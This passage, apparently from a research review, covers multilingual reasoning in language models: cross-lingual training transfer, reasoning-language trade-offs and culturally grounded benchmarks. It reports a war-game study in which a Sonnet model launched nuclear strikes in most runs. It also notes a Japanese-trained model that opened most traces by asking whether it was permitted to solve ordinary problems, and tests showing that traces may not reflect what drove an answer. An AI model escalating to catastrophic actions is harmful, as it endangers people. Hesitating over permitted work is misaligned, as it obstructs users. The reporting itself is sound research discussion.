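| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| French | 23.0 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 25.6 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

Training in any of these languages improved all the others. Training in Spanish improved French by only 1.0 point less than training in French did. English was often not the best language to train in, and for Swahili it was the worst in the table. Training in Swahili improved Swahili by 32.2 points, compared with 20.5 points from training in Telugu, the next-best language.

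That advantage was much smaller on the 30 types of task that the models had not practised. Swahili training raised Swahili scores by 7.4 points, and Bengali training raised them by 6.6. French scores rose slightly more after Thai training (9.4 points) than after French training (8.7). So much of what Swahili training adds is probably familiarity with how the practised puzzles are worded in Swahili. Gains on new kinds of problem depend much less on the training language, as the shared-reasoning view predicts.

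The gains varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Three of the nine were "base" models, which had only been through pretraining, and they improved greatly. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on school mathematics, which was not part of the training, rose from about 17% to 78% in the training language and by almost as much in other languages. The training probably taught the model to write out its steps and present an answer using mathematics it already knew, since it is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from mazes and Sudokus.

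The standard Qwen3-4B, which its developer had already trained to reason, improved by only about one point on the same mathematics. Transfer between languages was also weaker on its training tasks. Training in Swahili raised its Swahili score by 22.0 points, while training in French, the next best language, raised it by 7.5.

### Losses in other languages and on harder problems

The training also had serious drawbacks for models that could already reason. The next table gives the average change, in percentage points, on the three harder levels of PolyMath across 18 languages.

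| Trained in | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +16.8 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| German | +17.2 | −22.6 | −12.7 |
| Telugu | +17.8 | −18.5 | −28.5 |
| Swahili | +17.8 | −25.5 | −25.7 |
| All eleven | +16.9 | −22.4 | −8.9 |

Qwen3-8B solved just under 40% of these problems before the training, so it lost most of its ability to solve them after training in Telugu. The base model started at about 4%, so its score could barely fall. Losses were small when the training problems were in English but usually much larger when they were in another language, and they also occurred in languages not used for training. After training in German, for example, Qwen3-4B lost 23.8 points on hard problems in German and 35.4 points on the same problems in English.

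Dobler and colleagues rewarded English reasoning in every row of this table, so a change in the reasoning language is unlikely to explain the pattern. The language of the questions alone made a large difference, but they did not find out why. Like several other recent projects, they left out the KL penalty, which some developers add to discourage a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. They expect that it could reduce the losses but might also limit the gains. They also trained each version only once. They used the same settings for every model, so better settings might avoid some of the damage.

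A narrower loss appeared in tasks that involve English words, such as spelling them backwards or counting their letters. After training in Swahili, Qwen3-4B scored 19.2 points lower on these tasks when the instructions were in English, but 6.6 points higher when they were in Swahili.

*IRIS* (2026) also found that English examples stabilise training. Reinforcement learning on problems in Marathi, an Indian language, stagnated or made the model worse, while adding English problems produced steady improvement. *IRIS* concludes that English is necessary for stable training in several languages. That is too strong, because all nine of the models that Dobler and colleagues trained could learn from Swahili or Telugu alone, at least on average and on the tasks they were trained on. Adjusting the difficulty of the problems to the model may have made this possible. English problems seem to help preserve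 what a model can already do, but they do not seem necessary for it to learn something new.

### Imitation and reinforcement

The examples so far suggest that reinforcement learning carries over better than supervised fine-tuning. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared the two directly. They translated sets of mathematics problems and trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base on them, either by having the model imitate worked solutions or with GRPO. These are some of the resulting MGSM scores:

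| Training | Average of ten languages | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 63.4% | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuning in English | 45.2% | 64.7% | 26.2% | 6.9% |
| GRPO in English | 62.7% | 85.8% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Fine-tuning in German | 46.3% | 63.9% | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| GRPO in German | 71.5% | 91.0% | 63.3% | 15.9% |

GRPO was far better in almost every language, both with this model and with a second one, SmolLM3-3B-Base. A model that goes from 1.2% to 47.5% in Bengali after training in English must already have understood a good deal of Bengali. Scores in Swahili hardly changed, probably because a model this small can't read it well enough for better reasoning to help. That would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that misreading causes most of the Swahili gap in small models.

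GRPO may work better than fine-tuning because it strengthens solutions the model produced itself, while fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate solutions from another source. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on correct solutions generated by a model already trained with GRPO. With German problems, this method averaged 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 71.5% for GRPO. Fine-tuning can therefore achieve most of the gain if the examples suit the model. But producing these examples required GRPO, so the result doesn't show that developers could do without GRPO.

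The advantage of German over English is more surprising, since the model had seen much more English. Huang and colleagues suggest that German grammar might encourage more general strategies, but their measurements suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the two trained models may be reasoning in different languages. On German questions from a harder mathematics test, the model trained with GRPO in English reasoned in German 96% of the time, while the one trained in German had stopped reasoning in German and, in the published example, reasons mostly in English. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the language of the training problems from the effect of the language of the reasoning.

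When Dobler and colleagues rewarded English reasoning throughout, training in German no longer had an advantage. On task types not included in training, models trained in English and models trained in German both improved by an average of 8.7 points across the 14 test languages. The reasoning language can't explain the whole advantage, because Qwen2.5-3B also scored higher on English questions when trained in German. But SmolLM3-3B scored slightly higher on English questions when trained in English, so the Qwen2.5-3B result may be specific to that model.

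Yang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same 1,000 English problems for both. Fine-tuning raised the English score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.8% to 76.8%, but lowered its average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 27.4% to 22.1%. GRPO raised the English score to 79.2% and the average for the three low-resource languages to 29.5%. Fine-tuning doesn't always hurt such languages. The s1 models were also fine-tuned, and their Swahili scores improved greatly. However, they learned from long reasoning traces and could reason in English, whereas Yang and colleagues required a response in the language of the question.

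Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a model learns nothing from a problem when it fails every attempt, which is a weakness in low-resource languages. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, for example in an African language, and attempts it. The teacher also sees an English translation and a correct English solution. Training then moves the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's, so the model can learn even from failed attempts. In 17 low-resource African languages, this method did substantially better than GRPO. Since the teacher is the same model with help in English, the results suggest that the model had abilities it could not use in those languages.

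### Related languages

If transfer depends on what two languages have in common, training in Arabic should help Hebrew more than Korean. Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese are Semitic languages that build many words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested them on Hebrew, Amharic, Maltese, Japanese, Korean and French. Each question came with a passage and four numbered answers, and the models had to choose a number without writing out any reasoning.

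They found no special benefit for the Semitic languages. Models that did badly before the training improved everywhere, and models that did well hardly changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved the most:

| gpt-oss-120b | Hebrew | Amharic | Maltese | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 30% | 32% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| After Arabic training | 85% | 52% | 73% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
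| Before training, with a reasoning trace | 88% | 61% | 90% | 92% | 91% | 96% |

When Haj Ahmed and colleagues let the original model write a reasoning trace before answering, it did even better than the trained model in all six languages (last row). The original model could already understand the passages but had trouble choosing an answer immediately, and the Arabic examples taught it to do so. The improvement in Hebrew should therefore not count as learning to read Hebrew from Arabic. A before-and-after comparison can make it look as if a skill has transferred between languages when the model has only learned how to take the test.

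A regression on all seven models confirmed that starting accuracy was the main predictor of improvement. Among languages with similar starting scores, the Semitic ones gained 8.2 points less than the others. This gap isn't evidence that relatedness hurts, because each language had only 100 questions and Amharic was difficult for every model. The researchers also found no clear advantage for Hebrew from sharing a script type with Arabic, but the two scripts share no letters, so this test can't show whether shared letters would help.

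Dobler and colleagues' puzzle results suggest that training in a related language can help a little. None of their models trained on Italian. On familiar types of task, performance in Italian improved by 25.8 points after training in Spanish and 25.0 after French, compared with 22.1 after English. On unfamiliar types, the improvements were 9.3, 8.8 and 9.2 points, so the advantage of related languages disappeared. Similar words and phrases may help a model recognise a type of puzzle it has practised without making it better at reasoning.

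### What applies to larger models

In these experiments, reinforcement learning improved reasoning in most languages that the model could already read, whatever the training language. The size of the improvement varied much more from model to model. It was largest for base models and others that had not yet learned to present their answers well, and smallest for models that already had extensive reasoning training, which also had the most existing performance to lose.

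Nearly all the controlled experiments used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for frontier models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) compared models on matched mathematics problems in 15 languages and found that model size was the strongest predictor of success, ahead of the amount of text available in a language. Larger models and reasoning models had a smaller gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, but neither size nor reasoning helped much with languages whose structure is very different.

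Strong models also have less to gain from this kind of training. The average score of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the Arabic experiment at 671 billion parameters, rose only from 88.2% to 90.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 already does almost as well in Swahili as in English on Global-MMLU, so more Swahili training could hardly improve its Swahili score.

It is less clear whether forgetting remains a danger at that scale. DeepSeek's distilled models scored low in some languages even at 32 billion parameters, with 38.0% in Swahili and 14.4% in Telugu on MGSM. Frontier developers can avoid much of the risk by keeping many languages in training, although mixing eleven languages did not protect Qwen3-4B. They would also need to check for losses on difficult problems. After training in a single language, Qwen3-8B improved by about a point on average on school mathematics, but its score on harder problems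 fell by 14 points or more.

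## Whether it matters which language a model reasons in

Most reasoning models write their traces in English, whatever the language of the question. According to the second of the three main views, a model translates a question into English, reasons, and translates the answer back. On this view, English traces are to be expected from a model trained mostly on English, and developers should accept them. Unlike a lean towards English in the model's internal states, the language of the trace is visible to users, and developers can change it.

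### The case for English traces

Models are usually more accurate when they reason in English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared the same models when prompted to reason in English and when prompted to reason in the language of the question. Reasoning in English was at least as accurate on both sets of reasoning problems, and its advantage was clearest in low-resource languages.

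*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* gives the most detailed comparison. It used the 14-billion-parameter s1 model, which normally reasons in English. To make the model reason in another language, the researchers translated its standing instructions, told it to think only in that language, and started its trace with a translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out." They tested every combination of question language and reasoning language across the eleven MGSM languages. The table shows some of the results.

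| Reasoning language | All questions | English questions | Swahili questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4% | 94.4% | 59.6% |
| French | 83.7% | 94.8% | 55.6% |
| Chinese | 82.2% | 96.8% | 52.0% |
| Japanese | 81.9% | 94.4% | 47.6% |
| Thai | 80.7% | 94.8% | 45.2% |
| Bengali | 78.9% | 93.2% | 45.6% |
| Telugu | 71.5% | 84.0% | 32.4% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 84.0% | 44.4% |

Reasoning in English worked best overall, but its lead over French, Chinese and Japanese was small. On English questions, the model did as well reasoning in Thai as in English, although all its reasoning examples were in English. This is good evidence that reasoning is one skill shared by all languages. Only Telugu and Swahili were much worse.

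The language of the question mattered more than the language of the model's reasoning. Forcing the model to reason in Swahili about an English question lowered its score by 10 points, while asking the question in Swahili and letting the model reason in English lowered it by 35. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that small models fail in Swahili mainly because they misread the question.

Reasoning in English also takes less computation. Traces in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili often ran to more than 3,000 tokens, and reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French. The likely reason is that models split the same sentence into more tokens in these languages. The researchers stopped each trace at 8,000 tokens, so some of the Swahili errors may come from traces being cut off.

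### What an English trace can lose

Mofakhami and colleagues object that only people who read English can inspect English traces. Suppose a model puts Hangeul Day on 3 October and tells a Korean user that Minji has 190 pages left. The user will probably notice the wrong date at once if the trace is in Korean, but a user who can't read an English trace has only a plausible number to judge by.

They also warn that a model can lose intent or nuance when it translates the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that when models reasoned in English about MGSM problems, translation mistakes caused 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. The paper counts these as errors the model would have avoided by reasoning in the language of the question. That seems optimistic for low-resource languages, because a model that mistranslates a Swahili phrase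 has probably misunderstood it and could misunderstand it just as easily while reasoning in Swahili. The paper also found that models were generally more accurate when they reasoned in English.

Models also preserve some of the detail by quoting parts of the question in its original language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* examined s1's traces for questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese. At least 92.5% of the sentences were entirely in English. In most of the others, the model quoted a phrase from the question and then worked out in English what it meant, a pattern the researchers call "quote-and-think".

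In one example, the task is to find the total number of rolls of fibre in a robe that takes two rolls of blue and half that amount of white. The problem is in Japanese. In its trace, the model quotes the phrase about the white fibre and works out that the word for "that" refers to the blue, so the robe takes one roll of white and three rolls in total. The model then rules out a slightly different Japanese wording that would have changed the amount of white fibre.

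The researchers argue that this goes beyond translation, because the model is reasoning about how the Japanese sentence is built. The example supports their claim and shows that an English trace can keep the original wording. But they did not test whether quoting makes answers more accurate. The quoting came from s1's English training examples, which also quote phrases from the question, so other models may not do it.

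### Asking for a readable trace

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six open reasoning models to think in the user's language while answering questions in eleven languages on school mathematics, graduate-level science and American competition mathematics. The models often used a different language. When DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model was told to think in French about competition problems, it nearly always used English. When told to think in Japanese about Japanese questions, it used Chinese 80% of the time.

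Qi and colleagues then began the trace for the model with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the language they wanted it to use. The table shows how this changed the 32-billion-parameter model's results, averaged over languages.

| Problems | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
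| Science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |

Making the traces readable did not reduce accuracy on easy problems, where the model was mostly complying already, but it reduced the number of correct answers on the hardest ones by a third. Outside mathematics, *MET* (2026) found that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language, without training it to do so, also lowered its moral reasoning scores by an average of 2.17 points.

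A little training did not remove the loss of accuracy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the target language nearly every time for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly. A few hundred examples can evidently teach a model which language to write in, but they give it very little practice at solving hard problems in that language.

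### How reinforcement learning pushes traces into English

More training can make the problem worse if it rewards only correct answers. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on school mathematics translated into Ukrainian. At first, about 83% of the words in its traces were Ukrainian. Between roughly the 100th and 250th training steps, the model switched to English, and by the end only 0.3% of the words were Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose sharply during the switch.

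The paper's explanation is that a few of the model's attempts at each problem happen to be in English. If those succeed more often than the others, GRPO reinforces them, so the next batch contains more English.

The researchers could largely prevent the switch by making the model's word choices less random during training, so that it rarely tried English. This makes it possible to see how much of the improvement depended on English:

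| Llama 3.2 3B on Ukrainian problems | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| After training, traces mostly in Ukrainian | 65.6% | 37.4% |
| After training, traces in English | 70.9% | 47.6% |

The model made about two-thirds of the gain on school mathematics while still reasoning in Ukrainian, but hardly any of the gain on competition problems. Less random attempts also give the model fewer chances to find a good method in any language, so reasoning in English may not account for all of the difference.

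Hard problems can also trigger the switch. Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote 94% of its words in Korean when trained on Korean school mathematics, but only 14.5% after the researchers added harder problems. The languages a model will stop using are difficult to predict. The same Qwen model kept using Ukrainian but stopped using Thai, while Llama did the reverse. OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, stopped using all five languages tested, including Chinese.

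Rewarding the model for staying in Ukrainian kept its traces in Ukrainian but lowered its accuracy. The paper concludes that developers face a persistent trade-off between accuracy and readable traces. However, its main experiments used models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and later work with longer or broader training has found a smaller loss of accuracy.

### How far training can close the gap

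Dobler and colleagues, whose puzzle training was described earlier, also trained models with a reward for reasoning in the language of the question instead of English. On languages used in training, models rewarded for using English did so in 90.7% of attempts, and those rewarded for using the question's language did so in 94.9%. The models rewarded for English scored higher by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was larger for questions in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for those in French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

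In a few languages, two of the models kept reasoning in the question's language even though they were rewarded for reasoning in English. Their scores were close to those of models rewarded for using the question's language. The reward therefore made little difference when it didn't change the language of the reasoning, which helps to show that the English reasoning itself caused the lead.

The averages probably make other languages look better than a complete comparison would. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues skipped any language that appeared in fewer than 2.5% of a model's original traces. For SmolLM3-3B and most of the Qwen3 models that already had reasoning training, this left only Chinese. Some large gaps remained even among the languages they trained. On easy mathematics, the smallest Gemma model scored more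 than ten points higher in English than in some other languages.

Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, dealt with models that never reason in the target language by first fine-tuning them on far more data than Qi and colleagues had. They collected about 2.5 million English examples from existing datasets, covering mathematics, science, code and general subjects. They used Qwen3-32B to translate every question, reasoning trace and answer into German, French, Italian and Spanish. After removing faulty translations, they had the same examples in all five languages, with about 11 billion tokens per language.

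They trained separate copies of SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B for each of the four new languages. They first trained each copy to imitate the translated examples, then used reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO) on 20,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, the right language and the right format, and penalising repetition. The table gives average accuracy on six tests in the target language before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

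| Language | SmolLM3-3B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 → 55.8 → 63.7 | 59.9 → 42.6 → 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 → 64.6 → 70.2 | 63.3 → 44.2 → 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 → 62.5 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 51.7 → 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 → 60.9 → 61.8 | 67.9 → 45.4 → 58.7 |

Both models reasoned only in English at first, and all the final versions reasoned only in the target language. Imitation changed the language but lowered accuracy, severely in OpenThinker3. Reinforcement learning restored all the lost accuracy in German and Italian, but OpenThinker3 was still 12 points down in Spanish and 9 in French.

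Gurgurov and colleagues say that their German and Italian models match or outperform the original models reasoning in English. On average they do, but the original models did not get the extra training. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on the English examples raised its average on English tests from 74.3% to 77.0%, so a copy given the same amount of training on English traces would probably have improved too. OpenThinker3's German score also fell from 61.3% to 57.7% on mathematics and science, which the average doesn't show because the score rose on reading and general knowledge. Switching from English therefore probably lowers accuracy more than the table indicates, though still much less than forcing the language with a prompt does.

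All four languages are European and have plenty of text. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) shows how much a model's earlier training matters. After a short round of fine-tuning, Jinnai rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but only 3.1% of its traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. A version that other developers had trained further on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. That version remained competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests but fell behind on Japanese mathematics and science, perhaps because most of its practice problems were in English.

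The model also began 85% of the traces Jinnai examined with a question, in Japanese, about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. An automatic reward can check whether a trace is in Japanese, but not whether a Japanese reader would find it useful.

### Whether the trace determines the answer

A readable trace is useful for checking an answer only if the answer depends on it. A model could reach its answer some other way and produce a trace that had no effect on it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) by changing traces and seeing whether the answers changed.

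In one experiment, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model had to reason in the language of each MGSM question. The reasoning traces were then swapped between languages, and the model had to answer immediately. Its accuracy depended mostly on the language of the trace. It answered 87% of Telugu questions correctly with Chinese traces, but only 40% of Chinese questions with Telugu traces. The language of the question had a smaller effect. With the same Swahili traces, the model scored 33% on English questions and 26% on Swahili ones.

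The researchers also translated the traces into English before swapping them. If the model had reasoned well in Swahili but had trouble reading its own reasoning, this should have helped a great deal. Translation raised accuracy by at most three points for Swahili traces and usually lowered it slightly for Telugu ones, so the faults were mainly in the reasoning rather than the language used to express it. Some of them were probably misreadings of the question, since the questions were also in Swahili and Telugu.

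Zhao and colleagues also changed a number in the last sentence of the trace. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model then gave the wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English, 43% in German, 57% in Japanese and 60% in Swahili. The researchers conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. This is true of this model, but copying an obvious mistake is also a weakness. The model may be better at detecting in English that the last sentence contradicts the rest of the trace.

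The pattern varied between models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model copied the wrong number less often in Chinese (7%) than in English (24%), and Qwen3-14B rarely copied it in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the test problems were in the Qwen3 models' training data and that the models had memorized the answers. But when they removed the last third of the trace, Qwen3-14B lost 75 points in English and 69 in Japanese, and a model that had memorized the answers shouldn't have needed that part. Qwen3-14B may not have copied the wrong number because the correct one appeared a few lines earlier.

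In most of the models in these experiments, changing a German or Japanese trace changes the answer at least as often as changing an English one. This gives a user some reason to trust traces in those languages as much as traces in English. The experiments do not show that a trace in any language includes everything that influenced the answer.

### Culture and judgement

If a model recalls local facts better in the local language, reasoning in that language might help with questions about culture. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, for each question, whether to reason in English or one other language, such as the language of the culture concerned. They had each model reason in both languages, then trained it on the trace that led to the better answer.

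On CulturalBench, a set of English questions about 45 countries and regions, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 78.2% to 81.6% and Qwen3-32B's from 81.3% to 82.0%. The models also recalled fewer cultural facts per trace, but a larger share of them were correct. For Qwen3-32B, that share rose from 45.8% to 56.7%, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Ye and colleagues argue that larger models gain less than smaller ones from switching languages in school mathematics, but just as much in questions about culture.

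The better recall may not come from the change of language, because the models also learned from traces selected for good answers. The largest model's overall gain was also under a point. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* forced s1 to reason in the language of culturally specific questions and found small, inconsistent gains. Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning model scored 86.7% on a test of everyday Japanese morality, compared with 88.3% for the model he started from. It also did worse on translated moral questions from English-speaking countries, so it had probably lost some general judgement during its training on mathematics and code, and reasoning in Japanese did not make up for that loss.

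The choice of language can have a much larger effect when a question has no correct answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put Anthropic's Sonnet in a war game and instructed it to reason in either English or Japanese. With an English prompt, it launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The prompt was identical in the first pair, so translation differences cannot explain the drop. This is one model in one scenario, and the instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate from 40%. Even so, two users could get opposite advice because the model reasoned in different languages, which neither of them chose.

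### When to prefer which language

If a user only wants the answer to a math or science question, the reasoning language hardly matters as long as the model is strong and the language is high-resource. *DeepSEA* found that frontier models benefit less from reasoning in English than open models do. For a small model answering questions in a language such as Swahili, reasoning in English is the better choice, though teaching the model to read Swahili would help more.

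The choice matters more to people who have to follow or check the reasoning. A trace they can read could easily be worth a loss of one to four points, but only if the model was trained to reason in their language. Forcing the language with a prompt lowers scores too much on hard problems, where people most need to check the work.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise, in which the model reasons in any language and then gives a short explanation in the user's language. This would avoid most of the loss of accuracy that comes from making the model reason in the user's language. But the explanation would be separate from the reasoning that produced the answer, so developers would have to test whether the two agree.

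## Reasoning problems written by native speakers

Most of the experiments so far used translated problems, which keep the cultural focus of the original. In *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) object that such tests leave out reasoning that depends on the local language or culture. If so, translated tests overstate how much of a model's ability carries over when someone in Mexico City asks about Mexican matters. School exams from other countries avoid translation, but Fabbri and colleagues note that these exams mostly test knowledge and are too easy for leading models.

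They therefore had native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese write 1,055 new problems with short answers, in four categories:

- **Linguistic reasoning** depends on the rules of the language. One French riddle describes a word that is masculine in the singular and feminine in the plural. The answer is *délice* (delight).
- **Wordplay** includes puns and riddles. In one, a Norman and a Breton argue over who owns *mon chien Michel* ("my dog Michel"), which sounds like Mont Saint-Michel, an island near the border between their regions.
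- **Cultural reasoning** involves holidays, customs and ceremonies.
- **Mathematics with a cultural element** involves local calendars, currencies, units or ways of counting.

In one of the cultural problems, a Spanish speaker wants to be in Cancún for the Día de la Candelaria in 2026 and to have two full weekends at the beach. The question is when to fly. To reach the expected answer, a model has to:

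1. recall that the holiday is on 2 February
2. work out that this is a Monday in 2026
3. choose the weekends on either side of it, 31 January to 1 February and 7 to 8 February
4. allow for travel, which means flying out on Friday 30 January and back on Monday 9 February.

However, a trip from Friday 23 January to Tuesday 3 February also includes the holiday and two full weekends. It is one night longer, but the question doesn't ask for the shortest trip, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

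### Difficult by design

The writers tried each problem on five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and kept it only if at least three of them failed. Fabbri and colleagues tested 14 models in 2025. OpenAI's o3-pro scored highest, with 49.0%, while GPT-4o scored 12.4%. By June 2026 the top score on Scale Labs' *MultiNRC* leaderboard was 65.2%, and two other models were within the margin of error. Scale Labs has since tested newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, on other benchmarks, so current models could probably score higher than 65.2%.

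Because of the filter, these scores don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary questions about France or Mexico. Suppose the writers discarded nine easy problems for each one they kept. A model that solves all the easy problems and scores 45% on the test would solve 94.5% of everything they wrote.

The filter also raises the share of faulty problems, because a model that correctly answers a problem with a wrong answer key appears to fail. If 30 of 1,000 drafts had a wrong key and most models failed 20% of the others, the filter would keep the 30 faulty problems and 194 sound ones, so 13% of the test would be faulty. Two native speakers reviewed each problem and probably removed many such errors, but they missed the Cancún problem.

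### The same problems in English

Native speakers also translated the 580 cultural and mathematical problems into English. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models on both versions.

| Problems | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original | 29.8% | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics, in English | 30.8% | 37.8% | 35.8% |
| Cultural reasoning, original | 31.7% | 26.2% | 36.9% |
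| Cultural reasoning, in English | 26.7% | 29.7% | 38.3% |

Fabbri and colleagues report that models scored about 10 points higher on the math problems in English, with nearly all of the gain coming from the Spanish and Chinese problems. The gain is surprising because the English versions require the same local facts, so a model that didn't know the facts or couldn't do the calculation should have failed in both languages. When a model succeeds only in English, it probably misunderstood the original problem or couldn't recall the facts when asked in the original language.

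Fabbri and colleagues favour recall as the explanation. In one of their examples, someone leaves home with four green banknotes and a silver coin with a golden edge, and returns with 200 euros. Asked in French how much was missing, o3 mistook the coin for a two-euro piece and answered 202. Asked in English, it recognised the coin as one euro and correctly answered 201. But this difference could be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question on two attempts, and asking the French mathematics problems in English hardly changed average accuracy.

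Translation may also have made some problems easier. One Spanish problem concerns a fridge in Tijuana that costs "20 milagritos", tax included. The buyer makes twelve monthly payments, each equal to the tax on the fridge, and then gets back the tax on the total. Reaching the published answer of 16,355.56 pesos requires interpreting *milagritos* as slang for thousands and using the 8% tax rate that applies near the US border, not the usual 16%. A translator who writes "20,000 pesos" removes the need to interpret the slang. Fabbri and colleagues had their translators preserve the logic of each problem instead of its literal words, so clarifications like this are likely.

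Two other experiments support this explanation. When the models were told to reason in English about the original problems, their average math score didn't change in French or Spanish and rose by only 1.8 points in Chinese. When they had to translate the problems into English first, their average on the whole benchmark fell slightly, from 31.5% to 30.4%. So translation into English helped when a person did it, but not when the model did. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the average includes wordplay, which translation tends to destroy.

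The gain in English also depended on the model. On the Spanish mathematics problems, o3-pro scored 24.5% in Spanish and 42.4% in English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.5% in Spanish and 42.4% in English. The Spanish wording evidently had little effect on Gemini's performance.

The filter also favours English, because it kept only problems that at least three models failed in the original wording and did not test the translations. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same filter applied to the French mathematics problems and the cultural problems, where English brought little or no gain. Translating the English versions back into plain Spanish would help separate the remaining explanations. If scores stayed high, that would mean the original wording was the obstacle, while a drop would mean English was helping the models recall the facts.

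Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the cultural problems depend on facts so specific that models often lack them in either language. Average scores were similar in the two languages, but models often solved different problems in each. Of the translated problems that a model solved in at least one language, it solved only 35% in both, on average. Hupkes and Bogoychev found a similar mismatch with simple factual questions.

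### One set of templates for 20 countries

For *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 question templates with blanks. One template lists four gifts and asks how many would be suitable for a friend's wedding in a particular culture. Native speakers in 20 countries filled in the blanks with local content and wrote four possible answers. They were told to avoid stereotypes and obscure trivia. The team did not select questions that models fail. Three other native speakers then answered each question in the local language, and all three agreed on about 91% of the questions.

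Each template has labels for the reasoning it needs and the aspect of culture it covers. There are seven types of reasoning, such as causal, temporal and mathematical, and 22 aspects of culture, such as food, naming and funerals. The questions about Egypt and Japan use the same templates, so the reasoning stays roughly constant while the culture changes. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

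| Model | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 43.4% |

The gap between languages is small for strong models and large for small ones, as it is on translated tests. Local subject matter therefore doesn't by itself create a large gap, at least when the facts are common knowledge in that country. The gap was widest in Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects.

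*Macaron* is still partly a translated test. The native speakers wrote each question in English first, and an AI model later corrected the grammar of the English text but not of the local-language text. Both steps probably favour English a little, and they exclude anything hard to express in English, such as a pun.

The multiple-choice scores may also overstate what models know. Elsetohy and colleagues turned each question into one true statement and one false one, and counted the pair as correct only if the model judged both correctly. The leading reasoning models got 62.1% of pairs right, and the open models got 18.2%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the open models probably tended to give the same answer to both statements.

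Mathematical questions were the hardest type for 20 of the 21 models, and the five hardest templates were all "how many" questions. Models averaged 37.5% on the template about wedding gifts, compared with 92.5% on one about which country someone with a given surname probably comes from. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to recall obscure facts and also calculate exactly.

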